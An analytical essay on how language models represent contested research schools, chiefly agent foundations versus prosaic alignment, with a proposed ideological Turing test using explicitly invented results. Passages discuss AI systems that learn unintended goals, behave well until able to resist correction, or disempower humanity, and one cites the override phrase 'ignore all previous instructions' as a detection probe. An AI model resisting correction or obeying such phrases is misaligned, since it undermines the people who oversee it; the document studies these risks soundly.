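Every model criticised proposals more reliably than it supported them. This held across left and right, since the proposals included an aviation tax and a third legal gender as well as life sentences for teenagers and a ban on burqas in public. One possible reason is that some proposals were drastic, and a model can more easily list the drawbacks of imprisoning children than argue wholeheartedly for it. A habit of giving balanced answers doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the request didn't call the proposal good or bad, GPT gave mostly balanced answers on 77 of the 107 proposals and DeepSeek on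 only 11, yet the two followed "good idea" requests about equally often.

With those requests, no model mostly opposed any proposal. That is less surprising given that Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral request asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. They warn against reading the result as a sign of general political support.

The labels record which side a response took but not how well it argued, so a weak essay in favour of the euro counts as full compliance. The researchers had also not finished checking the grader's labels against human coders. Even so, the result suggests that models may criticise a proposal more readily than they defend it. If so, they may hedge more when asked to argue for a research school's programme than when asked to argue against it. Asking for the positive case for each school keeps this difference out of the comparison.

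Each request in the Swedish study was also made without prior context. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the team next wants to study what happens when a chatbot has a user's history. Until more is known, a researcher who has spent an hour criticising agent foundations with a chatbot should open a new conversation before asking it to argue for the field.

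*Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Hadi Asghari and Filip Biały's test with the world of geometric shapes, gives the clearest evidence about the quality of each side's case. All seven models, from late 2024, recalled Rawls's main ideas correctly, but only four recalled Nozick's correctly, and a fifth partly succeeded. The gap was smaller when the models had to apply the theories, with five succeeding for Rawls and four for Nozick. Claude Sonnet 3.5 went against the trend, applying Nozick's theory well but giving only generic egalitarian proposals for Rawls.

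In some of the failures, the models filled gaps in Nozick's theory with ideas from Rawls's better-known one, even though Nozick specifically rejected those ideas. Qwen2.5-7B referred to Nozick's "theory of justice as fairness", which is Rawls's name for his own theory, and credited Nozick with Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Llama-3.1-8B made a similar mistake. A grader who looked only at depth and tone might well have rated these answers equal to the ones about Rawls.

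Asghari and Biały suggest that the models did worse on Nozick because Rawls is better known. To estimate how familiar the models were with each philosopher's writing, they measured how well the models could predict passages from it. All four models for which they had figures predicted a famous passage by Rawls better than a famous one by Nozick, which supports the explanation. But all four predicted a less famous passage by Nozick better than one by Rawls. One passage of each kind per philosopher is too little to settle the matter. The two models that confused the theories were among the smallest tested. Today's leading models would probably not make this mistake about such famous philosophers, but the risk is greater with a less documented school.

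### When the evidence is lopsided

Equal treatment can mislead readers when one side has much better evidence. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* makes the related criticism that none of the five categories in OpenAI's evaluation measures accuracy. Anthropic says that Claude should be accurate on every topic, but its paired-prompt test measures three other things.

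The even-handedness rubric can penalise honesty. Suppose a model is asked to argue that human emissions are warming the climate, and then to argue that they aren't. If it presented the real evidence for each claim, it would make a strong case for the first and a weak one for the second. The rubric scores pairs on whether their evidence is similarly strong, so this pair should fail. To pass, the model would have to hold back evidence for the first claim or make the second look better supported than it is. A tester can avoid the problem by leaving out questions that evidence has largely settled, but somebody then has to decide which questions those are.

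One reply to the objection is that stating a view doesn't mean endorsing it. "People who reject human-caused warming argue that..." can begin an accurate statement even though the view is false, and readers may need that statement to understand a neighbour or anticipate an opponent. This is a good defence of the ideological Turing test, but it doesn't justify requiring equal evidence, because a faithful account of a poorly supported view shouldn't make it look better supported than it is.

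The defence also depends on readers knowing whose view they are reading. Someone who saw one of GPT-5.4's unattributed arguments outside the survey by Stray and colleagues could mistake it for the model's own assessment. It is safer to ask the model to attribute the view to its holders, and then to ask separately how well the evidence supports it. Corrections belong in the second answer, because adding them to the first would misrepresent what the holders say.

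Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that complete neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, because it is subjective and because training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. They recommend approximating it instead, but even that requires deciding which views to include. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, called for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources". Under that wording, a school with a dozen members who publish mostly on forums might not count as significant, nor its posts as reliable, before anyone had assessed its arguments.

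Prosaic alignment researchers can point to experiments on existing models, while agent foundations researchers rely more on mathematical results and on arguments about systems nobody has built. A grant reviewer needs to see this difference in evidence. If a model cites as many experiments for one school as for the other, the reviewer should check that all the experiments exist.

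## How models represent a little-documented school: agent foundations

Members of the agent foundations school have made their arguments in a technical survey, forum posts and dialogues. A grant reviewer can check whether the experiments in a model's answer exist, but has to know an argument already to notice that the model has skipped a step.

### The case in the school's own texts

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote *Why Agent Foundations?* in 2022 because newcomers looking for an explanation found scattered fragments and one post that made the case entirely in metaphor. He thought his attempt mostly failed because it gave the abstract reasons without the intuitions behind them, but it is still the best place to start.

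Wentworth begins with a deliberately naive plan in which people label an AI's actions as good or bad and train it to do the good ones. The labellers will sometimes call bad things good, so training favours whatever looks good to them. The AI may also learn a goal that fits the labels in training but departs from them elsewhere. Wentworth compares this to humans using condoms even though evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness. Both faults are easy to miss because the results look fine at first glance.

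Flaws in a measure become serious under strong optimisation. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. In Wentworth's example, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones, then rewarded it for their weight and got lumps of steel. A powerful AI would optimise much harder than a factory manager, so flaws in the measure it was given would be more serious.

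Wentworth denies that every measure must fail this way. Suppose engineers worry that a device leaks secrets by radio, and they make sure the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary could still extract information from subtler statistical patterns. If the engineers had ensured zero *mutual information*, no adversary could have learned anything. For example, let the internal signal *X* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the device leak *X*². The correlation is zero because the positive and negative values cancel out, but anyone who sees the leak knows whether *X* was zero, so the mutual information is about 0.92 bits.

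Wentworth calls a definition that survives this kind of pressure a "True Name". One reader objected that real signals never have exactly zero mutual information. In a comment under *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. Let *u* measure what people really want and let *v* be a proxy that never differs from *u* by more than ε. If *x\** is the best option according to *u*, and the AI picks *x̂* because it is the best according to *v*, then

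$$u(\hat{x}) \ge v(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \ge v(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge u(x^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

However hard the AI optimises, people lose at most 2ε. A proxy is dangerous when it stays close to *u* in the situations people have checked but differs greatly from it in the situations that optimisation leads to. Labelling familiar cases more accurately doesn't fix this problem.

Wentworth thinks alignment needs True Names for several concepts. With a robust definition of human values, or of something that reliably points to them, an AI could optimise for that target without the definition failing. With robust definitions of "goal" and "optimiser", researchers could inspect a trained system for an optimiser with an unintended goal. People who look for these definitions soon find they also need definitions of abstraction, counterfactuals and the way an agent models its world.

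*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that existing concepts are inadequate for describing agents that are part of the world they act on. Standard theories describe an agent that stands outside its world, like someone playing a video game who sees a screen, presses buttons and never has to think about their own brain. A real agent is smaller than the world it belongs to, so it can't hold a complete model of that world. It may also share the world with copies of itself, it can change itself, and its parts may work against one another.

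The leading theoretical model of an agent outside its environment is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and needs more computing power than any of them contains. The school's members have long said that AIXI fails as a model of an agent inside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call these failures "commonly asserted" and set out to prove that they occur. Hutter invented AIXI, so he was trying to prove a criticism of his own theory.

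Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the trouble using an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and tries to get as much money as possible. The agent searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

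1. Suppose that *P* has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, which makes the first half of *P* true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if *P* is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this much.
4. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then one can prove *P*. In symbols, □(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.
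5. The agent therefore finds a proof of *P* and takes the $5.

For Demski and Garrabrant, the $5 example shows that researchers can't yet define "what would happen if I did otherwise" for an agent that can predict its own behaviour. They think developers who build powerful systems while confused about such basic concepts will be in a bad position, and that work on making AI more capable probably won't clear up the confusion. Nobody in the school expects a real AI to lose $5 this way, and Demski and Garrabrant say they aren't imagining future systems written in formal logic, or systems that cause accidents by being "bad at counterfactuals".

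They also argue that testing is a weak substitute for understanding. Suppose people want a program that only ever prints 1, that printing 0 would be a catastrophe, and that they can't read the code. Among programs of length *L* that print 1s and eventually print a 0, the longest wait before the 0 grows faster than any computable function of *L*, so no feasible amount of testing can rule out the worst case. Averaging the wait over all programs of that length hardly helps, because the number of programs grows only exponentially. The argument is valid, but it assumes an arbitrary program that nobody can read. Training doesn't pick programs arbitrarily, and interpretability researchers are trying to learn to read the programs it produces.

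In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI also expects a "sharp left turn" as systems improve, when their abilities start to generalise very widely but their alignment doesn't generalise nearly as well. Good behaviour that researchers observed beforehand may then break down. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he says that aiming a generally intelligent AI at anything at all looks harder than deciding where to aim it.

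People might still solve alignment by luck. Wentworth concedes that markets and reputation gave people good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either, and that one form of encryption was obviously secure before anyone proved it. But people also repeatedly got markets and encryption wrong, often with disastrous results. He argues that without a sound definition, researchers wouldn't know they had failed at alignment until it was too late.

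### Disagreements inside the school

Members disagree about how to look for the definitions. According to *What is John Wentworth's research agenda?*, Wentworth studies agents that already exist, such as bacteria and markets, and asks which kinds of agents tend to result from evolution, training or competition. MIRI has instead listed the properties an ideal agent should have and then searched for mathematics that satisfies them.

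Markets also led Wentworth to doubt the familiar description of agents as expected utility maximisers. Under coherence theorems, roughly, a system behaves as though it maximises expected utility if nobody can drain money from it through a series of trades. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he recalls trying to work out a financial market's utility function and coming across a theorem that even an ideal market may not have one. The market's overall preferences can depend on how wealth is divided among its traders, and trading changes that division.

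John Wentworth publicly debated his claims about markets with Yudkowsky. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs that debate and a conversation the next morning. Its writer invented the examples in Wentworth's part and asked him to check the result. Wentworth said his views were never "importantly misrepresented". So a member of a school can be satisfied with an account of his views in someone else's words, though this writer had first argued with him in person.

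Members also differ over how much to claim for the work. Wentworth set out to explain why some researchers expect no substantial progress on alignment without it. Demski and Garrabrant present their problems as an intellectual puzzle and leave aside the long debate over whether alignment depends on solving them. They compare their work to science and most other alignment research to engineering. Alex Altair of the research group Dovetail, in *Agent foundations*, argues that the field isn't really mathematics or science, and adds that his ideas "are not well-communicated". Another post, also called *Agent foundations*, says the comments on Altair's post left the question unsettled.

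A big reason for Soares's pessimism about alignment is that almost nobody works on the technical problems he finds most central. Many people instead attribute it to a belief that alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level, an explanation he calls "flatly false". Summarizing the school as considering alignment nearly impossible would therefore misrepresent him, though it might sound like a strong version of his view.

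### The prosaic reply

Paul Christiano, a leading prosaic researcher, accepts much of this case, so a model that says prosaic researchers think alignment is easy badly misstates their view. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 response to Yudkowsky, opens with a long list of agreements. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so that commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He also doubts there is any reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to optimise as hard as possible, which is close to Wentworth's point about proxies.

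Christiano's main disagreement with Yudkowsky is about experiments. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the further claim that they can't learn much from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, as well as interpretability standards they can't yet meet, so they can learn plenty from trial and error.

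Christiano also expects capabilities to rise gradually. Developers keep training a system as it becomes more intelligent, and he argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires its alignment to survive one drastic jump. He thinks that before any AI can overpower humanity, other AIs will be able to speed up alignment research by suggesting ideas and finding faults in proposals. People can use that help because checking research is usually much easier than producing it.

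He finds evolution a weak analogy because it had no intentions, whereas developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks animal breeding is a closer one. If people had bred humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, he thinks those humans would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the most intelligent of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, it might break down only far beyond current human abilities. He also thinks MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is weak evidence that the idea is unworkable, because so few people have tried.

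Christiano had argued since 2016 that if developers reach general intelligence with existing techniques, researchers can already study nearly the same alignment problem they would face then. Learning that the problem was insoluble would also be vital, because humanity would then have to rely on coordination to avoid catastrophe.

Members of the agent foundations school have answers to some of this. One is that breeders could start with friendly humans, but nobody has an aligned superhuman AI to start from. Another is that experiments are most useful when there is a theory of how far their results extend. In an exchange on Arbital, a site for explaining technical subjects, someone who appears to be Christiano suggested first checking whether every alignment problem could be attacked as an ordinary learning problem. Yudkowsky mainly worried about whether anyone could test their disagreement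 before the stage where a failure would be critical.

That worry is close to the crux. If alignment gets worse gradually and visibly as systems improve, researchers can find and fix the faults. If a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction, the earlier experiments will have been falsely reassuring. There may also be a middle case, where the pressure against human control rises slowly enough for prosaic methods to cope for some time.

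Even leading members of the two schools struggle to state each other's views. Yudkowsky once began a long critique of Christiano's proposals by saying he didn't claim he could pass Christiano's ideological Turing test. Christiano largely accepted the difficulties Yudkowsky raised, but not his account of Christiano's current beliefs.

### Why a model might state the school's case badly

One reason is that agent foundations has few researchers and so produces little text. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that active organisations in technical AI safety have the equivalent of 604 full-time staff. The three active groups it classes as agent foundations have eight of these, or 1.3%. It treats MIRI's technical work, which had a staff of ten, as having closed in 2024. The count is rough. It omits Wentworth, for example, and a researcher in the field objected that it misses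 safety work at organisations that don't use the label.

Agent foundations also has far fewer papers than research on the insides of models. Shallow Review, a website that catalogues technical AI safety research, lists 10 papers under agent foundations and another 20 under the three neighbouring agendas of natural abstractions, learning theory and agents that modify themselves. Its 14 categories of research on the insides of models list 202 papers, 44 of them on a single technique, sparse coding.

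These figures measure recent output, and the school's main texts are older. Wentworth's argument may appear many times in a model's training data, in copies, quotations and replies. But a model whose knowledge of agent foundations is vague could fill the gaps with machine-learning ideas. Two small models from 2024 did something similar in Asghari and Biały's test, where they filled gaps in Nozick's theory with Rawls's ideas.

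The form of the texts may matter more than their number. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page has at times been a stub with a list of posts, with Wentworth's first, *Embedded Agency* second, and a dialogue about rockets third. In a dialogue, a writer answers one person's questions, and a summariser can mistake those answers for the writer's whole case. Yudkowsky complained about this in the introduction to the first of his published conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He asked people to write that he "sketched a hypothetical" in a conversation in September 2021, not that something was his "main scenario".

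Outsiders have written much of the material about agent foundations. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) says that its writers are not specialists in almost any of the field and spent only about two hours on each entry. It asks readers for corrections, and an agent foundations researcher corrected the section on his own work under the 2024 edition. A model that read the uncorrected entry would repeat its mistakes.

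A model could also go wrong by preferring papers that look academic or are widely cited, since it would choose the survey *Embedded Agency* over Wentworth's forum post. Demski and Garrabrant deliberately left out the argument for why alignment needs their research, while Wentworth's post is mostly that argument. The model would therefore describe the puzzles accurately but give no good reason to work on them. The short description in Alignment Forum's *Agent foundations* is similar. It mentions that some people consider the work necessary, then lists questions drawn mostly from *Embedded Agency*. That models favour the survey over the post is a guess.

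Training on human preferences might push in the same direction. A rater who doesn't know the school will probably prefer an answer in familiar terms, and may mark down an answer with the claim that the field's basic concepts are confused. This is also a guess, and raters could equally favour some of the school's ideas.

### What recent models know

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from decision theory, one of the school's main subjects. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can no longer change what is in the closed one. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and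 Soares developed, recommends taking only the closed box, because it treats the choice as the output of a decision procedure that the predictor has also modelled. The school cares about such cases because an agent inside the world may have to deal with copies of itself or with others who can predict it.

Recent models know these ideas well and seem to favor them. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 trials. When Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, rejected causal decision theory, it also mostly preferred theories from LessWrong. A round of reinforcement learning made Kimi 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct, so training can change such preferences.

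In an informal check, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* found that all the models took one box in Newcomb's problem. It lists several possible reasons, one of which is that LessWrong members are among the people who write about decision theory online. If that is the reason, a small forum has had a large influence on what models say, and models have learned its ideas despite having little text to learn from.

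Agreeing with a conclusion doesn't show that a model can reproduce the reasoning behind it. jacktlab points out in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* that the reasons a model gives may differ from what drives its answer. In the pilot tests, models were less likely to favor cooperating with a copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma than taking one box in Newcomb's problem, though the two problems have a similar structure.

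DTBench, a larger test, measures skill and preference separately. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. 407 questions have an objectively correct answer, and the other 130 test which theory a model favours. Sample questions in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) include whether exact copies should cooperate when the second can't see the first one's choice, and whether someone about to face a Newcomb problem with transparent boxes should buy and wear a sleep mask.

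A model could answer every question about boxes or copies correctly and still wrongly describe the school's aim as programming functional decision theory into an AI. The questions don't test whether the model can explain why the school studies these problems.

A model that can search also depends less on what it learned in training. The post that states the case in order is first on LessWrong's list for the subject, so a model that looks there will find it. A search could also turn up recent arguments that the model's training missed, such as those in two June 2026 posts that link to Wentworth's. One offers a Kantian refutation of agent foundations, and the other calls the demand for empirical grounding a "meaningless valley of compromise".

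The claim that models state this school's case unfairly is a hypothesis, because apparently nobody has published a complete ideological Turing test of a model on any subject. The claim is more plausible for a short answer from a small model without search than for a long answer from a leading model that has just read Wentworth's post.

### Two summaries side by side

Both of these summaries are constructed. The wording of the first is typical of general overviews of AI safety.

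> Agent foundations is a theoretical approach to AI safety associated with MIRI. Its proponents worry that advanced AI may not share human values, for example because of reward hacking, and that empirical methods such as red-teaming cannot provide guarantees. They use decision theory and logic to design provably safe AI systems. Critics say this work is too abstract to apply to modern neural networks. Most researchers regard theoretical and empirical work as complementary.

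The second follows the texts by Wentworth, Demski and Garrabrant, and Soares.

> Training on human judgements gives an AI a goal that matches what people want only in the situations they have checked. Strong optimisation leads it into other situations, where the goal no longer matches. Some definitions still hold under strong optimisation, and alignment needs such definitions of goals and optimisers so that researchers can recognise them inside a trained system. Today's concepts assume that an agent is separate from its world, and they fail for an agent that is part of it. Work on making AI more capable probably won't fix these concepts. As systems improve, their abilities are likely to carry over to new situations better than their good behaviour does. People might still get alignment right by luck, but they could not tell whether they had.

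The table shows what became of each premise in the first summary.

| Premise in the school's texts | What the first summary has |
|---|---|
| A flawed goal can look fine until strong optimisation leads to new situations | "Reward hacking", which readers may know as a fault that engineers find and patch |
| Some definitions survive strong optimisation, and alignment needs them | Nothing |
| Researchers could use the definitions to inspect trained systems | A plan to design new systems that are "provably safe" |
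| Present concepts of agency fail for an agent that is part of its world | "Decision theory and logic", as tools that already work |
| Capability research probably won't repair the concepts | Theory and experiment as "complementary" |
| Abilities generalise further than alignment does | Methods that "cannot provide guarantees", which is true of any testing |
| Without the definitions, people couldn't tell whether they had succeeded | Nothing |

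"Provably safe" is the most misleading phrase in the first summary because it is partly right. Wentworth does want proofs, but he wants them to show that a definition captures the intended concept. A reviewer who reads the first summary will probably find the critics' objection decisive, since nobody knows how to prove a large neural network safe. The school's answer is that better concepts would help people understand such networks, but the reviewer couldn't guess that from the summary.

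Published descriptions contain similar mistakes. In EA Crux Project's *Technical AI Safety Research*, a wiki entry on the field, the section on robustness describes MIRI's focus as formal verification, or proving that a system meets a specification. An abstract of Soares's post in an online bibliography says that dealing with the central difficulty "just requires" an optimiser that can work on concepts people choose. The word "just" makes this requirement sound minor, but Soares considers it the hard part. People may have written both descriptions, so they aren't evidence of how models represent the school, but models learn from pages like these.

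The second summary has some advantage in this comparison because it is about 50% longer. But the first could have included some of the missing premises if it had left out the critics and the remark about most researchers, which don't belong in a statement of the school's own case. No member of the school has approved the second summary either. It combines Wentworth's argument that alignment needs better definitions with a survey whose authors chose not to argue that point, and it takes its premise about abilities from Soares. A member who accepts only some of these claims could fairly object that the summary doesn't describe any particular member's view.

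## Running a test with members of a research school

The members of a small school can say which of two summaries states their view better, but asking them properly takes some planning. Suppose that a tester can recruit fifteen members of the agent foundations school as judges, and wants to compare ten of their own statements with ten by a language model. (All results of this test are invented.)

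### Fix the claim and list its premises

A school holds many views, so the tester first chooses one disputed proposition, such as "alignment research needs a mathematical theory of agency before anyone can rely on a method for aligning AI". If the topic were vaguer, such as the importance of theory, a writer could make only remarks that nobody disputes. The tester should ask a few people in each school whether they accept the proposition, and choose another if prosaic researchers mostly agree with it too.

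Each member then works alone to list the premises that a fair statement of the case needs. The tester merges entries that mean the same thing and asks the members to mark each premise on the combined list as necessary, optional or wrong. The members supply the premises because a ready-made list, though quicker, would be limited by the tester's own understanding of the school. The premises that at least half the members mark as necessary form the main list. The tester keeps the others, with a note of who holds them, because they may belong to a separate branch of the school.

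Members should also list claims that outsiders wrongly attribute to them, for example that they aim to design "provably safe" systems. A statement of their position can include every necessary premise and still add one of these claims.

All this has to happen before any member sees the model's text. Otherwise a member may call a premise optional because the text reads well without it.

### Collect new genuine statements

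Ten members each write 300 to 400 words for a reader new to the field. Writers may also be judges, provided that nobody judges a pair containing their own text. The statements should be new, even though reusing published posts would save work, because the model may have learned those posts and the judges would recognise them. The statements should stay private until the test is over, and nobody should paste them into a chatbot. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* took similar precautions. It used new answers from Dennett, matched the model's answers to them in length, removed typographic cues and checked the model's answers for copied text.

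Style can easily decide the result. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, people chatted with a person and a machine at once and judged which was the person. They most often based their verdicts on linguistic style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and seldom on knowledge or reasoning. An editor who isn't one of the judges should therefore put all the texts into the same plain prose, without headings, lists or jokes.

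Heavy editing is better than light editing, because the test is about understanding and light editing leaves the prose recognisable. But heavy editing can damage an argument, so each writer has to confirm afterwards that theirs is intact. For the model's texts, a second editor can compare the text before and after editing. If the model skipped a step, the edited text has to skip it too.

### Obtain statements from the model and from human outsiders

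The wording of a request can change which side a model takes. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports an experiment with ten models on political topics. The models' stance moved by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale when researchers replaced one side's preferred terms with the other side's, and by 1.14 points when they built one side's premise into the question. Changing the terms alone reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models. Models also shifted towards liberal positions when a biography described the user as liberal.

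These experiments measured the models' own stance, and wording may matter less when the prompt asks for a particular school's case, but it is easy to control. The prompt should use the school's own name for itself, quote the proposition, and specify the same length and intended reader that the members were given. Each request should go in a new conversation with no information about the user.

A good prompt can also make a model look much better. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its prompt described a persona to adopt, but only 36% of the time when the prompt just told it to convince them that it was human. A test result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt. If a grant reviewer will type one plain sentence with search switched on, the tester should do the same. Repeating the test with a more detailed prompt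 can show how much better the model does with more guidance.

The tester uses the first ten answers rather than picking the best. Ten answers to one prompt will probably have the same gaps, so it helps to write several equivalent wordings of the prompt beforehand and use each for two or three answers.

Prosaic researchers should write statements too, with the same instructions as the model and a bonus for passing. Gamba and colleagues gave their participants 25 minutes to prepare and made half of their possible pay depend on performance. If the model fails, the prosaic researchers' results show whether any outsider could have passed. The comparison also helps a reviewer decide whether to ask the model or a colleague.

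The test also needs one statement that members should be able to recognize as an outsider's. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which people took for the human 23% of the time. Since people usually identified ELIZA as the machine, guessing throughout can't explain their difficulty with the better models. A vague paragraph from a general overview of AI safety could serve the same purpose here. If members can't tell it from a colleague's statement, they are either reading carelessly or comparing it with genuine statements that have very little substance, and a close result for the model is weak evidence of its ability.

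### Blind the judges and let them ask questions

Judges first read the texts one at a time, in random order. For each text, they list what it leaves out and say whether it states their view fairly and fully. They then see the texts in pairs and guess which one a member wrote. If the guessing came first, a judge who had just decided that a machine wrote a text might mark it down for that reason, as some people did in the survey by Stray and colleagues.

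Follow-up questions make the test harder to pass with memorised material. But in a live chat like the one Gamba and colleagues used, judges from a school of fifteen people might recognise a colleague within a few messages, and a model's instant replies would reveal which participant it was. Written questions avoid both problems. The member and the model answer each one in at most 150 words, the editor handles the answers the same way as the statements, and the judges receive both answers together.

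The tester can collect suggested questions from the judges and choose three for each pair, so that each writer answers only three. If all fifteen judges asked three questions about every pair, each of the ten writers would have to answer 45. Good questions change the problem, for example by asking which conclusion would still hold if one premise were false.

Some questions identify a machine without testing whether it understands anything. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, judges used small talk most often, in 61% of games, but they were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. The tester should exclude such questions, as Collins's organisers excluded personal ones.

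Judges guess once before reading the answers and once after. If they identify the model far more often the second time, it could write a plausible statement but couldn't develop the argument further.

### Score detection, recognition and missing premises separately

A single combined score would hide what went wrong. Judges may recognize the model's text by its prose and still accept it as a statement of their view. If their colleagues wrote hastily, judges may also fail to recognize a model's text that lacks a central premise.

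Two members who aren't judges check every text against the main list of premises, without knowing who wrote the text, and record whether each premise is present, distorted or absent. Suppose that the premise about strong optimisation is absent from one of the ten genuine statements and nine of the model's ten. If the texts were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in a thousand. The model's texts aren't fully independent, because they come from similar prompts, but the model is still plainly leaving the premise out. A small school can find a fault this large with twenty texts, whereas estimating a detection rate takes many more judgements.

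### What 66 choices out of 150 can show

Each of the fifteen judges compares ten pairs, for a total of 150 judgements. If the model's statements were indistinguishable from the members', judges would mistake the model's text for the genuine one about half the time. They do so 66 times (44%), so their detection rate is 56%.

The first step is to work out how far chance could have moved the 44%. If the judgements were independent, the standard error would be

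$$\sqrt{\frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{150}} \approx 0.041.$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 36% to 52%.

But the judgements aren't independent. A judge with a good eye for machine prose will catch the model in pair after pair, so ten judgements by one person contain less information than one judgement each by ten people. This is called clustering. If each judge makes *m* judgements and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by

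$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If each judge makes ten judgements, a correlation of only 0.11 between judgements by the same judge doubles the variance of the estimate. The standard error grows by a factor of √2, to 0.057, and the confidence interval widens to 33–55%.

Judgments also cluster by text, since most judges will catch an unusually bad one. When all fifteen judges see the same ten pairs, correlations of 0.04 within judges and 0.04 within pairs nearly double the variance. Nobody knows these correlations in advance, so the doubling is a planning assumption. After the test, the tester can estimate them with a statistical model that allows for differences between judges and between texts. Brand and colleagues used a model of this kind to allow for differences between raters, writers and individual arguments.

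The tester then compares the interval with a range chosen before the test. Suppose that parity means a rate between 40% and 60%. At 40%, the judges are right in 60% of pairs, so by the earlier formula they recognise the outsider in a fifth of pairs and guess in the rest. The model reaches parity if the whole interval lies inside the range, and fails if the whole interval lies below 40%. The interval of 33% to 55% and the narrower one of 36% to 52% both lie only partly below 40%, so the test has shown neither parity nor failure.

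A result entirely above 60% would need its own rule. It would mean judges can tell the texts apart but prefer the model's, perhaps because it is more polished than what a busy researcher writes.

It would be a mistake to pass the model just because the interval includes 50%, since a small test's interval is wide enough to include 50% even when judges choose the model's text well under half the time. With only 30 judgements, the model could pass with 11 choices (37%). *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* used a similar rule. Its undergraduates took LLaMA-3.1, with the persona prompt, for the human in 49 of 108 games (45%), which counted as a pass because it wasn't significantly below half. A simple 95% interval for that result runs from 36% to 55%, so it too would be undecided under the stricter rule.

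Gamba and colleagues handled a similar question better. They tested whether people were at least nearly as willing to repeat a debate as a writing session, and decided beforehand to tolerate a shortfall of up to five percentage points. They estimated that willingness was one point higher for debate, but the interval ran from 13 points lower to 15 points higher, so they concluded that they could not rule out a shortfall of more than five points.

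The last step is to find out how large the test should have been. Even if the judges had split exactly evenly, the interval could extend no more than 10 points each way. With doubled variance, that requires

$$n = \frac{2 \times 1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.10^2} \approx 192,$$

or about 190 judgements. (Many statisticians would accept a 90% interval for a test of equivalence, which lowers the number to about 135.) If the observed rate stayed at 44%, only four points from the edge of the range, the tester would need nearly 1,200.

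Planning for 190 judgements is also optimistic, because the observed rate will rarely be exactly 50% even if the true rate is. If the true rate is 50%, the tester would need about 525 judgements for an 80% chance of showing parity.

These figures assume that the extra judgements come from extra judges. Asking the same fifteen people to compare more pairs helps less, because it increases *m* and therefore the effect of clustering. If the correlation of 0.11 is entirely within judges, the fifteen would need to compare about twenty pairs each, or 300 in total, to be as informative as 190 judgements from a larger panel, and ten judges could not match that however many pairs they compared.

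### Repeat the test with the rival school

In the second half of the test, prosaic researchers list the premises of their own case, write genuine statements and judge, while members of the agent foundations school write as outsiders. The model gets the same prompt with the names and the proposition changed. Without this half, researchers couldn't tell whether the model scored poorly because it misunderstands agent foundations or because it writes poor statements of any research school's views.

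The tester should compare each result with that school's own baseline, because members of a school that argues constantly may reject many of one another's statements. The non-vegans in the British study were similarly lukewarm about their own side's reasons. Prosaic alignment has far more people to recruit from, but using more judges or stricter instructions for it would make the two halves of the test harder to compare.

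A difference between the schools is also harder to establish than either result alone. Suppose prosaic judges mistake the model's text for the genuine one in 52% of 150 cases, and the other school's judges do so in 44% of 150. With doubled variance in both halves, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The lists of missing premises will probably show sooner whether the model treats the schools unequally.

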